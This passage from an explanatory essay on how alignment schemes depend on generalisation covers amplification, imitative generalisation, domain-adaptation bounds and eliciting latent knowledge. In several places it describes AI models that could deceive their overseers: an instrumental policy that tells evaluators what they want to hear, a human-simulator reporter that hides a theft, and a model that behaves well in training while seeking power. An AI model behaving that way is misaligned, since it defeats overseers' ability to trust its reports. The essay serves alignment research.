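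Researchers have tried to weaken this assumption. Taylor and colleagues mention a version of KWIK that handles some cases where no candidate is right, but the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules. In the talk, Taylor proposed a "grain of truth" assumption instead. The system starts with probabilities Q over the possible rules, some better set of probabilities P exists, and for every rule f

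Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

for some constant k. It follows that Q gives any sequence of correct answers at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it, so its total log score is worse by at most ln k. With k = 1,000 this is about 6.9, however many questions there are. Unfortunately, all 6.9 could fall on one question, where P gives the correct answer 90% and Q gives it 0.09%. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a system could still avoid catastrophic behaviour in some settings, such as online supervised learning.

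**Nobody can answer.** For the predictor of ten weeks of human thought, nine questions would take 90 weeks of somebody's time. Many organisations could spare that, although the system would have to wait ten weeks for each answer. So a check that takes far too much work to run routinely may still be practical for settling a few disagreements. But it won't help with questions that nobody can answer, however much effort they put in. A wrong answer from the overseer is worse than no answer, because the system then discards the good candidate and keeps the bad ones. This could easily happen with the encryption number in the previous section.

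*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies agents that can make mistakes they can't undo. If one of two untried actions leads to permanent good fortune and the other to permanent disaster, an agent on its own can't find out which is which without risking the disaster. The agent in the paper can ask a mentor what to do, and it does so in states unlike any it has seen before. The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero, even when there are infinitely many states and nobody resets the agent after an error.

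The proof still relies on transfer. It assumes "local generalization", which means that what the agent learned in one state carries over to nearby states, though less reliably the further away they are. This is much weaker than assuming that a model trained on easy cases will handle hard ones. But somebody has to supply a measure of distance for which the assumption is true, and many measures treat two emails that differ only by the word "not" as close, even though their meanings differ. The guarantee also improves slowly. The bound on the agent's total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions of the space of states. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension, and about four million times as many with ten.

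If no mentor is available, the agent could decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) takes this approach for an agent whose policy works well on familiar inputs and behaves unpredictably on others. Abstaining is only useful if the agent doesn't do it all the time, and several papers from 2026 work out how good this trade-off can be. They consider a sequence of T inputs, most of which come from an ordinary distribution, while an adversary inserts the rest. The system is penalized for every wrong answer and for every ordinary input on which it abstains, but not for abstaining on the adversary's inputs.

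According to *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), a system can keep its mistakes proportional to d log T, and its needless abstentions to no more than two on average, if the ordinary distribution is known. Here T is the number of inputs and d measures how rich the set of possible rules is. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that if the distribution is unknown, the total of both kinds of error can be of order √T even for very simple sets of rules. For a million inputs, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000. The algorithms in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) don't need the distribution, but when they balance the two kinds of error, each can grow as T^¾, which is about 32,000 for a million inputs before counting constants.

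So to know when to stay silent, a system needs a good idea of what ordinary inputs look like. These results also allow a few mistakes, which KWIK doesn't. The algorithm for a known distribution learns the right answer after each mistake, so someone has to notice when it makes one.

### Building hard judgements from easier ones

Christiano's function J reflects his considered judgement if it matches the answers he would give when he can consult J. This avoids ten-week checks because no one ever has to think for more than a few days.

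Christiano notes in *Implementing our considered judgment* that at least one such function exists, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, if J's answers can be random. He can check J's answer to any particular question by spending a few days on it, but that answer may depend on far more than a few days of thinking.

In chess, for example, the person can decide whether white wins from some position by listing white's moves and asking J whether white wins after each one. If the answer is "yes" for any move, white wins from the original position. If the position is already checkmate, the person can see that from the board. As long as J is right about the later positions, the person is right about the earlier one, so someone who only looks one move ahead can play perfectly.

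In Christiano's design, J is a powerful predictor. Most of the time it predicts what the person would say. For about 1% of questions, the person also spends a few days answering properly, and that answer is added to the record J uses to make its predictions. This is still a lot of work. If a machine submits 1,000 questions a day, people would have to answer ten of them, which at two days each would keep 20 people busy. Christiano thought similar tricks could reduce the work further.

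His first version failed because it picked the training questions at random from all possible computer files. Nearly all such files are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and still be wrong about every meaningful question. The scheme no longer relied on transfer from short thought to long thought, but it now relied on transfer from gibberish to real questions. To fix this, he had the predictor also learn which questions J gets asked, and drew the training questions from those predictions. If the predictions are good, the person practises on the same kinds of questions that the machine asks.

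Two problems remain even if J predicts perfectly. One is that J can match the person's answers even when none of them are good. Christiano imagines an answer V so persuasive or confusing that anyone who reads it also answers V, whatever the question, so a J that always answers V passes every check. He thought this extreme case unlikely, since a person can answer some questions directly and wouldn't answer V to those. But he took milder versions seriously, particularly if people use J to search through huge numbers of possible answers. If careful scrutiny couldn't catch them, he would restrict J to questions that eventually reduce to ones a person can answer directly, as chess positions do.

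The other problem is that people might not be clever enough. A four-year-old with access to her own considered judgement would still have terrible views on political economy. Christiano thinks adults have a good chance of doing better, because we know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?", and a few days gives us time to use the answer. It's hard to see how to test this on questions harder than any people have answered so far.

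Iterated amplification reaches a similar goal in stages. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version called imitative amplification. A person answers questions with the help of a model M, and developers train M to imitate their joint answers. The developers then repeat the process with the improved M.

Suppose the person spends one hour on each question and can put ten smaller questions to M. At the start M is useless, so the first round teaches it to answer like someone who has thought for an hour. In the second round, each answer combines the person's hour with ten answers from M, for a total of 11 hours of thought. The third round gives 111 hours and the fourth 1,111. By the fourth round, M is therefore imitating more than ten weeks of full-time work, which is about 400 hours. Checking any of its answers against the process it is supposed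 to imitate still takes only an hour of a person's time.

But that check assumes M's ten smaller answers are correct. If each of the 1,111 pieces has a 1% chance of being wrong, and any mistake ruins the result, the final answer is right about once in 70,000 attempts. People would have to cross-check as they go, which works only if the checking removes errors faster than it adds them. Christiano compares this to running a computer with unreliable parts, where success depends on how reliable the parts are to begin with.

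A worse difficulty is that some work may not be divisible into smaller tasks. A person who spends ten weeks on a problem learns the subject along the way, and 400 people with an hour each might never solve it. Hubinger makes a similar point about flashes of insight. If people can always split a task into easier ones, then the limit of this process, an enormous tree of people consulting one another, can do whatever we need. Otherwise, developers who want the harder work done will have to trust some piece that nobody can check in an hour.

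The limit also assumes infinite training data and a perfect predictor. A real M learns from a finite number of answers and might behave well on all of them while planning to behave differently later. Hubinger therefore adds regular inspections, in which the person searches the new version of M for deception with help from the previous version and tools for looking inside the new one. He isn't sure these would work, since the new model could be more capable than its inspectors, and deception may be easier to hide than to find.

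### Looking for contradictions

Neither of these approaches helps much with the problem in *Learning and logic*, where a model has to estimate the probability of logical sentences that are too hard for anyone to evaluate. Christiano's suggestion was to train a predictor P against a challenger A. The challenger's job is to catch P contradicting itself, and it may use four kinds of check:

- **Splitting a sentence into cases.** For any sentences φ and ψ, P(φ) should equal P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
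- **Adding an instance to a general claim.** A general claim already implies its instances. If P gives 0.6 to "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", it should give the same probability to that claim together with "1,000,000 is the sum of two primes".
- **Rewording.** Two sentences that are obviously equivalent, such as "φ and ψ" and "ψ and φ", should get the same probability.
- **Observation.** Any sentence that people have observed to be true should get a probability of 1.

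Let N be a 500-digit number that nobody can factorise. P assigns a 70% probability to N having exactly two prime factors. Asked separately, it assigns 30% to "N has exactly two prime factors and the smaller one ends in 3" and 20% to "N has exactly two prime factors and the smaller one doesn't end in 3". These should add up to 70% but add up to 50%, so A has found an inconsistency without anyone having to know anything about the factors of N. A gets a reward, and P gets a penalty that depends on how far its probabilities are from the nearest consistent set.

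If P never violated any of these conditions, its probabilities would describe a coherent set of possibilities that fits everything people have observed. The checks are stronger than they look. A can force P to be right about the result of a long computation by taking it one step at a time. Similarly, suppose P is confident that some property holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number it holds for the next, but doubts that it holds for 1,000,000. A can keep halving the range until, after about 20 rounds, it finds two neighbouring numbers for which P gives the property different probabilities. The difference might be tiny if P's confidence declines gradually, though Christiano thought a cleverer search could limit this problem.

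However, P will never be completely consistent, so A will always be able to find something wrong and training will never finish. P ends up consistent only about the kinds of sentences that A tends to ask about. If A concentrates on trivial arithmetic errors, P's output for the sentence you care about could still be nonsense. Christiano considered this the most serious flaw, and said that the scheme is useless unless someone corrects it. He suggested rewarding A for finding errors in sentences that, according to P, are informative about the one that matters, or training a separate function to judge relevance. He admitted that there was no principled reason to expect either to work. The scheme still relies on transfer from the sentences A has challenged to the sentences people need answered, and without a good account of relevance we can't say how large the gap between them is.

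Another limitation is that the rules are all rules of logic. Mathematicians believe many things they can't prove because of statistical evidence, and these checks might never catch a contradiction in a P that ignored such evidence. People could judge the alleged contradictions instead, which would also extend the game to questions about the world. But then A would gain from misleading the judges, which is one of the problems that working in logic was supposed to avoid. The judges would also have to weigh partial inconsistencies against each other. Most of us hold a few beliefs that don't quite fit together, and it's not clear how much that should count against any one of them.

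### Letting people do the generalising

Christiano's idea of "learning the prior", which later acquired the name imitative generalisation, accepts that something has to generalise from the old cases to the new ones and tries to make sure that people do it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces it to his argument that neural networks have the wrong prior, meaning that they find some explanations plausible that people would consider absurd. The method is roughly as follows:

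1. Search for a hypothesis z, in a form people can read, that scores well on two things: how plausible people find it, and how well they predict the labelled cases when they assume it is true.
2. Take a random sample of the new, unlabelled cases and have people label them with the help of z.
3. Train a model on those labels, and use it on the rest of the new cases.

In the first step, models trained to imitate people's judgements do most of the scoring, because the search covers far too many hypotheses for people to score them all.

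Let's try this on the tanks. There are 40 labelled photographs, with the Soviet tanks in sunshine and the American ones under cloud. The new photographs come from all sorts of weather. Suppose the search has turned up two hypotheses. One is that bright pictures show Soviet tanks, which is right for all 40, and people who assume it give the correct label a probability of 99% each time. The other is that Soviet tanks have low, domed turrets. This is right for 38, and people who use it are 95% confident each time, including the two times they are wrong. People consider the turret hypothesis fairly plausible, at one in a thousand. They give one in a billion to the idea that a tank's nationality depends on the light. Adding the logarithms gives these scores, where higher is better:

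| Hypothesis | Plausibility | Fit to 40 photographs | Total | Total for 400 similar photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −20.7 | −0.4 | −21.1 | −24.7 |
| Turret | −6.9 | −7.9 | −14.8 | −86.3 |

With 40 photographs the turret hypothesis wins, although an ordinary network would probably have relied on brightness. People then label, say, 500 of the new photographs by looking at the turrets, and a model trained to imitate them labels the other 99,500. Because the 500 are a random sample, the model never has to label a kind of picture that was missing from its training, and developers can test it on any picture they like.

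The last column shows the result for 400 photographs with the same pattern. The evidence now outweighs people's doubts about the brightness hypothesis, so it beats the turret hypothesis. The turret hypothesis is sensible but too crude, and it falls further behind with each extra photograph. To avoid the problem, z has to explain the data nearly as well as the patterns a network would have picked up, which might include hundreds of details about wheels and hulls that nobody has put into words.

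For serious uses, z would therefore have to be enormous. Christiano's first suggestions ranged from a few pages of background material to a library of books, with another model to find and summarise the relevant passages. About a year later he thought instead that z would have to look more like the inside of the network. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the problem with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, thought z would probably be the network's weights. If so, people would need to understand what a neural network has learned by examining it, and if they could do that reliably, they might not need the rest of the scheme. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, said they didn't have anything "in mind here that actually seems like it would work", though she thought it was the right sort of direction.

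People may be able to use a huge z, because someone labelling a picture of a tank needs only the parts about similar tanks. Judging whether all of z is plausible is harder. If z consists of 1,000 independent statements and people are 99% sure of each, the chance that they are all true is about 0.004%. Real statements are not independent, so people have to know how they fit together, but nobody can hold more than a few in mind at once.

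*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that looking at a few statements at a time isn't enough. In a version of the argument, the statements are "it landed on 1 or 2", "it landed on 1 or 3" and "it landed on 1 or 4". Any two are both true with probability ¼, and all three are true together with the same probability. If we replace the last one with "it landed on 2 or 3", any two are still both true with probability ¼, but all three can't be true together. A person who can consider only two statements at a time can't distinguish a hypothesis with a decent chance of being true from one that is certainly false, and a model arguing for the false one could exploit this. Similar examples exist for larger groups of statements. Irving had hoped that people could estimate the plausibility of z from small groups anyway, provided that researchers understood when this fails and left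 enough safety margin.

Even with a perfect z, the labellers in the second step could generalise badly. If some Soviet tanks have flat turrets, the labellers will get them wrong, the model will copy the error, and comparing the model's labels with theirs will not reveal it. The scheme may still be an improvement, since people can read z and argue about it.

The final model might also have learned something other than imitating people. Shah pointed out that a system could seek power and give human-like answers only because this is useful for now. Drawing the labelled cases at random from the new ones doesn't rule this out, because the model might be able to infer the date or whether its developers can still retrain it, and these differ between training and use however careful the sampling is.

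## Stating what must hold for transfer to succeed

When developers can't remove a scheme's reliance on transfer, they often say that they expect the model to generalise. This claim is hard to dispute because it could mean several things. They may think that the new cases aren't very different from the old ones, or that training tends to find sensible rules. Either assumption could be false while the other is true. Learning theory gives a way to distinguish them.

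### A bound on the error in new cases

Take the model that sorts a British retailer's emails into complaints and praise. Suppose the retailer buys a furniture company and wants to use the model on that company's emails, which nobody has labelled. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the retailer's emails the source and the furniture emails the target. Let H be the set of rules the model might learn. They proved that every rule h in H satisfies

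ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the rule's error rates on the source and the target. The other two terms need more explanation:

- **d** measures how different the two kinds of email are. Take any two rules in H, and compare how often they disagree on source emails with how often they disagree on target emails. Then d is twice the largest gap you can find this way, so it lies between 0 and 2.
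- **λ** is about the single rule in H that does best on both kinds of email together. It is that rule's error rate on the source plus its error rate on the target.

If the source error is 2%, d is 0.3 and λ is 1%, then the target error is at most 2% + 15% + 1% = 18%. So a model that gets 98% of the retailer's emails right might get almost one in five furniture emails wrong.

The proof has three steps. Suppose the best joint rule is wrong about 0.4% of the retailer's emails and 0.6% of the furniture emails, so λ is 1%.

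1. The model and the best joint rule can disagree about an email only if one of them is wrong. So they disagree on at most 2% + 0.4% = 2.4% of the retailer's emails.
2. The rate at which two rules disagree rises by at most ½d, or 15 points, when we move to the furniture emails. So they disagree on at most 17.4% of those.
3. The model is wrong about a furniture email only if it disagrees with the best joint rule or that rule is wrong too. This gives 17.4% + 0.6% = 18%.

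d depends on the rules as well as the inputs. For example, if the furniture company's customers all write in a strange font, that matters only if some of the rules in H depend on the font.

We can check this on the expression n² + n + 41. Let H contain only two rules, one that looks for a divisor and one that always answers "prime". The source is n from 0 to 39 and the target is n from 40 to 79. Every source value is prime and seven of the forty target values are composite, so the two rules never disagree on the source and disagree on 17.5% of the target. So ½d is 17.5%, and λ is zero because the divisor rule is always right. For the rule that always answers "prime", the bound is 0 + 17.5% + 0, which is exactly how often that rule is wrong on the target.

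### Which terms developers can estimate

The source error is easy to estimate from labelled emails that the developers held back.

In principle, developers can also estimate d without labels for the target. They collect emails from both companies and train a classifier to tell which company each one came from. If the best classifier they can find gets 42.5% of each company's emails wrong, only slightly better than guessing, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.425 − 0.425) = 0.3.

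This estimate has two problems. First, finding the best classifier is computationally infeasible for most sets of rules, so developers have to use the best one they can train. A poor classifier makes the two kinds of email look more alike than they are, so the estimate may be too low, and the bound is guaranteed only if it isn't. The second problem is sampling error. The full theorem includes a correction for this, but for the sort of linear classifier that Ben-David and colleagues used in their experiments, with 1,600 word features, the correction would still be about 0.86 with a million unlabelled texts of each kind, making the bound more than 86%, which is too high to be much use.

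Their experiments used product reviews, with clothing as the target. When the source was books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 50%, the error rate of random guessing. But actual errors increased with the estimated distance. I would treat the bound as a guide to what could go wrong, not as a source of reliable numbers.

Nobody can estimate the remaining term, λ, without labels for the target, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of those labels wouldn't need to transfer a rule. For the reviews, they ignored λ because one rule probably works for every product, since people use many of the same words to praise a novel and a deep fryer. This is plausible, but it's a judgement about how people write reviews and doesn't follow from the data.

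For Taylor's predictor of ten weeks of thought, a small λ means that some rule the model could learn predicts both short and long deliberation well. If long deliberation depends on a kind of planning that no learnable rule can reproduce, λ is large. The model could score well on short questions in either case, so we can't use that score to tell whether λ is small.

### Why a weaker assumption isn't enough

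It's tempting to hope for a cleverer algorithm that avoids these terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed that there isn't one, at least without further assumptions. They considered learners that get labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and looked at three assumptions:

- d is small.
- λ is small.
- The right answer to any given input is the same in the source and the target. The usual name for this is covariate shift.

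If d and λ are both small, even a simple learner does well. If only one of them is small, success isn't guaranteed, even when the covariate shift assumption holds.

In a version of their example, a lottery sells tickets numbered 1 to 2,000. A learner knows that every odd-numbered ticket lost and has to predict the results for the even-numbered ones. It considers rules of the form "tickets below some number win, and the rest lose". Any range of ticket numbers contains the same number of odd and even tickets, give or take one, so d is at most 0.002. Covariate shift holds too, since each ticket has only one result.

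But the even tickets may all have lost or all have won, and the learner sees exactly the same data in both cases. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Only λ differs between the cases. It is 0 if the even tickets lost and about 1 if they won.

The primes illustrate the other failure, since λ is zero there but the labels below 40 fit both rules.

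"Honest" probably means the same thing in hard cases as in easy ones, but this only establishes covariate shift, so it doesn't help much. The developers still have to explain why the model would learn a rule that fits this meaning in the hard cases.

Two common engineering methods have the same weakness. The first trains a network so that its internal representations of source and target inputs look alike, which makes d small by construction. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which a small d and a low source error don't guarantee a low target error. In the lottery example, a network could represent tickets 1 and 2 as "pair 1", tickets 3 and 4 as "pair 2", and so on. Odd and even tickets would then look identical, and the network could be right about every odd ticket and wrong about every even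 one.

The other method gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target. For an alignment scheme, this might mean concentrating on the hardest questions that people can still check. In the impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that look the same to the learner. Reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to almost zero in one, and increases it from zero to almost 100% in the other. I still think training on hard questions is usually sensible, but it isn't guaranteed to help.

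In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that in some settings, unlabelled target examples reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs. But they also show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger. This is worrying for a system that takes ordinary text, since there are more possible paragraphs than anyone could collect.

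### What an average leaves out

Suppose all the terms were tiny and the bound on the error rate was 0.1%. The error rate is an average over the target inputs, and it counts every mistake the same. A bound of 0.1% would be excellent for sorting emails, but an assistant that runs a million commands could still get 1,000 of them wrong, and every one of those mistakes could delete a backup without exceeding the bound.

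Developers could ask for a much smaller bound, such as one in a million. They would then need to know that, for every pair of rules in H, the rate at which the two rules disagree differs by at most one in a million between the two kinds of input. Even noticing a difference of that size would take millions of examples.

Averages are even less informative when a planner carries out whichever plan a reward model scores highest. A reward model that wildly overrates one plan in 1,000 performs very well on average. But a batch of 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated plan, which the planner will then probably choose. So the developers have to measure error on the plans the planner chooses.

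### Two policies that give the same answers

We can't use the bound to predict which rule training will find when several fit the labels equally well. Christiano has studied a version of this problem in which one of the rules is to answer honestly.

Suppose an AI system trades shares and also answers questions about what is happening in the world. It buys shares in a company because it has worked out that the executives are in merger talks. Christiano wants it to use this knowledge in its answers too. The obvious way to train it is to pick questions that people can answer reliably and reward the system for giving the answers people give.

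Under what he calls the intended policy, the system answers honestly, to the best of its ability. Under the alternative, the instrumental policy, it gives whatever answer would get a good score, which in this set-up means saying what the human evaluator would say. The two policies agree on the training questions because the evaluators know the truth. Asked about secret talks that no evaluator has heard of, a system following the instrumental policy would say there aren't any.

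In the bound, λ can be close to zero because the intended policy is good on both kinds of question. But d is large because the two policies rarely disagree in training and often disagree afterwards. So whether transfer succeeds depends on which policy the training process produces.

After years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many optimists expect sufficiently clever models to generalise in the intended way, mainly because honesty seems simpler than predicting the evaluator. A system that trades shares well must already have a detailed model of the world, so to answer honestly it only has to put part of that model into words. To predict the evaluator, it also has to work out what the evaluator has seen, what they would conclude from it, and where they would go wrong. If training favours simple policies, it should favour the honest one.

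This argument assumes that both policies fit the labels equally well. But evaluators make some predictable mistakes. For example, they might trust any receipt with a letterhead. When an evaluator wrongly marks a forged receipt as genuine, only the instrumental policy matches the label.

Suppose the instrumental policy takes 500 more bits to describe than the honest policy, and that training halves a policy's weight for every extra bit. All questions are yes-or-no, and each policy assigns 99% probability to one answer. The evaluators make a predictable mistake on 1% of the questions. On each of those, the instrumental policy assigns 99% to the recorded label and the honest policy assigns it 1%, so the instrumental policy gains log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits, over the honest policy.

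| Labelled questions | Predictable mistakes | Gain for the instrumental policy | Policy that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 66 bits | Intended, by 434 bits |
| 5,000 | 50 | 331 bits | Intended, by 169 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 | 663 bits | Instrumental, by 163 bits |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6,629 bits | Instrumental, by 6,129 bits |

The switch happens at about 7,500 questions, so the usual remedy of collecting more data makes things worse. Halving the rate of mistakes only moves the switch to about 15,000 questions. Random mistakes don't matter here, since neither policy can predict them.

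I made up the 500 bits, and real training doesn't follow this rule exactly. But as with the tank photographs, enough data of this kind outweighs any fixed preference.

Success therefore depends on how many of the labelling mistakes the model could recognise. In Christiano's example, an evaluator counting the chairs in a room misses one hidden behind something. If the model can't tell that the chair is there either, the bad label doesn't favour the instrumental policy. He has also suggested penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than another, so that evaluators needn't judge close cases, where they are more likely to be wrong.

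**Reusing a model of people.** The simplicity argument has another weakness. A system that trades shares has to predict people anyway, so it may already contain most of what the instrumental policy needs. Christiano illustrates this with a system whose model of the world takes a trillion bits. Answering honestly takes another 10,000 bits, because the system has to translate its own concepts into English. Predicting the evaluator's reply takes only 1,000 more, because the system can look it up in the model it already has. The instrumental policy is then 9,000 bits simpler, even if nobody has made a mistake.

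Hubinger examined this in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He thought it very plausible that the honest policy could make up the difference, because a good model of people contains a lot of information about what their words mean, and the translation could reuse it. But this might not work if the system models people as collections of neurons, since it would be hard to work out the meaning of "merger" from neurons. It might also fail if the system's model of how people use language includes their biases, because the translation could copy those too.

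Christiano proposed a training method meant to give the two ways of answering a more equal chance of being learned, by requiring them to agree on trusted examples. Hubinger found loopholes in several versions. One version required the answers to agree only on questions that people could understand. A model of people who understand nothing meets this requirement trivially, so the requirement did nothing to make honesty easier to learn. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it was basically fatal to that version.

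### When the model and the evaluator use different concepts

So far, I've treated the translation into English as a minor difficulty, but it could be the hardest part if the model doesn't divide up the world the way we do. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats this as the centre of the problem. Its example is a vault that contains a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's machinery. One component, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage looks just as good if somebody steals the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor can presumably represent the theft and the picture, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted the footage. Eliciting latent knowledge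 means getting the system to report them.

To do this, the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. It might learn to be a direct translator, which finds the part of the predictor's state that concerns the diamond and describes it. Or it might become a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage. The direct translator is the intended policy and the human simulator is the instrumental one, and both get a perfect score in training.

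The predictor may have nothing that corresponds to "in the room". It might only track what is at each point in space, and the translator would then have to work out which points count as the room. That wouldn't be too hard. But the predictor might instead represent the world as atoms, or in a form that no person would recognise as concepts. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

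Christiano and colleagues went through a series of possible solutions and looked for a case where each one fails.

- **Penalise complicated reporters.** This favours the translator when the predictor is small. But the human simulator only has to describe how people think, so it stays the same size as the predictor grows. The translator may need to get bigger, and could eventually be the more complicated of the two.
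- **Get better labels.** Someone could tamper with the camera themselves and then label the footage, so that the labels are right even when other people would be fooled. A reporter that simulates an extremely thorough person would pass this test too. It would still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody knows.
- **Let AI assistants improve our understanding.** This could close the gap, but training might teach the predictor things more cheaply than any process of research could teach them to us.
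- **Penalise slow reporters.** Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is done, it's already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, although it isn't yet clear whether it is. A reporter that stops there and says "yes" is faster than one that waits to find out.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. Two worlds can produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and missing in the other. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, while a translator gives different answers. But a reporter could also earn this reward by adding random details to its answers, so the reward would need some further restriction.

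Christiano and colleagues deliberately search for worst cases, rejecting a method as soon as they find one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They do this because a method that works on human-level systems might stop working soon afterwards, without much warning. This seems a reasonable way to look for a method you could rely on indefinitely, but it doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. Some of the counterexamples need a predictor with a very strange view of the world, and a developer could reasonably reply that language models learn from human writing and probably share many of our concepts. But the scheme then depends on this being true, and the developer should say so.

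### Do capabilities or alignment generalise further?

Behind these technical questions is a broader disagreement about what to expect by default.

Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, argued in 2022 that capabilities will generalise further than alignment. He expects that some system will eventually become good at things far outside its training, such as bioengineering, and that its good behaviour will then turn out to have been shallow. His main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants. Their intelligence generalised well enough to get people to the Moon, but the goal did not generalise with it, as people's use of contraception shows.

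He also gives a reason to expect this asymmetry. A system with false beliefs about metal will build bridges that fall down, and it can learn from those failures. Many different learning processes therefore lead to roughly the same true beliefs and useful skills. Slightly wrong goals don't make bridges fall down, so nothing similar corrects them.

The best reply to Soares's argument is that developers can tell a model what they want and correct it millions of times, whereas evolution couldn't explain genetic fitness to an ape or correct the ape for eating something for the wrong reason. A language model also has some idea of what people value long before it can design a pathogen. I find this reply fairly persuasive for behaviour that people can judge. Where people can't judge the behaviour, developers can't correct it, and Soares's argument is as strong as before.

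In 2024, AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the opposite, that a system will be able to predict what we'd think of an outcome long before it can produce that outcome. On this view, it's usually easier to recognise a good outcome than to bring one about. An agent trying to cure a disease faces uncertainty that builds up over thousands of steps, whereas a judge only has to assess the result. People also write about their values constantly, so a model learns a lot about them from ordinary text. A reward model is often a small addition to a large language model, which suggests that values aren't hard to represent once a system can model the world.

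A defender of Soares would reply that knowing what people value isn't the same as acting on it. A con artist may understand an elderly widow's hopes better than her children do. The knowledge a system needs to answer honestly about whether we'd like something also lets it predict what an evaluator wants to hear. Judging is also easier than doing only when the judge can see what happened. The people watching the vault are good at telling whether a picture shows a diamond, but if the picture is fake, that doesn't tell them whether the diamond is in the vault.

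I think the two claims are mostly about different things. Millidge's evidence is about whether a system can recognise what we value, while Soares is worried about what it will pursue. Both could be right, so it matters which of these a scheme needs. A model that flags plans people would object to mostly needs to recognise what we value, provided that nothing is searching for plans that fool it. An agent that acts alone for ten weeks also needs to pursue what we value, and Millidge's argument gives much less support for that.

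What happens when generalisation fails also depends on whether the agent's skills or its goals fail to transfer first. If its skills fail first, the agent gets stuck and somebody has to finish the job, whereas an agent that keeps its skills but loses its intended goals may do the wrong job very well. A high success rate on long tasks is therefore poor evidence for alignment, unless someone has also checked how the agent achieved it.

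### What a proposal should state

A proposal should state the following for each component that relies on transfer. The examples are for a predictor that learns from an hour of human thought and then predicts ten weeks of it.

1. **The two kinds of input, and what chooses them.** The developers test the predictor on questions from a fixed list, but a planner will choose the questions in use.
2. **The error rate on the checkable kind, and how they measured it.** For example, it is 2% on questions they held back.
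3. **How far apart the two kinds are for the rules the model might learn.** It isn't enough that the questions look similar. The developers should look for rules that agree about an hour of thought and disagree about ten weeks, such as one that ignores changes of mind.
4. **Why one learnable rule would do well on both.** This is the claim that λ is small. It can't come from the training labels, so it has to rest on something else, such as evidence that people use the same methods for long problems as for short ones.
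5. **Why training would find that rule.** The developers should name the most plausible alternatives, including predicting the evaluator, and estimate how many of the mistakes in their labels a model could predict. If the component is supposed to supply values to maximise, they also have to deal with the many rewards that explain the same behaviour.
6. **What the model's concepts have to share with ours.** If people will ask the predictor why it expects some conclusion, the developers need a reason to think that it can translate its reasons.
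7. **The worst single mistake, and how many of those the scheme can survive.** If the answer is none, an average error rate isn't enough, however low it is.
8. **Which of these assumptions they have tested.** Some can be tested on questions whose answers the developers know but keep from the model, as researchers have done by training strong models on the labels of weaker ones.

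## Testing transfer where the right answer is known

Nobody can measure how well a scheme does on questions without known answers, so developers can look for questions that pose a similar difficulty but have known answers. They train a model only on the questions that stand in for the ones that people can check, then test it on the rest.

In the example of the model that judges whether n² + n + 41 is prime, the developers can check the answer only for n below 40. Suppose they can check the similar expression n² + n + 17 for any n. It is prime for every n from 0 to 15, but at n = 16 it is 289, or 17 × 17. They train a second model in the same way on n from 0 to 15, then test it on n from 16 upwards. If the second model answers "prime" every time, their training method tends to produce the rule "always answer prime", and they should distrust the first model too.

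Developers would learn much less from training on the original expression with n below 20 and testing on n from 20 to 39. A useful test needs test cases where the bad rules they worry about give different answers from the good one.

Developers usually run this kind of test on a different model from the one they plan to use, so the result is evidence about the training method. For instance, if they want a model that predicts ten weeks of human thought, they might train another model to predict a minute of thought and test it on a day's.

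### Quick judgements and slow ones

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried something close to this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They wanted to predict what a person concludes after careful thought, using mostly judgements made in a hurry. Ought, a research organisation, ran the project with Oxford researchers. Its *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that a slow judgement could take five hours, so collecting many of them is very expensive. Ought was also interested in iterated amplification, where the model M has to learn to imitate slow judgements from a limited number of examples.

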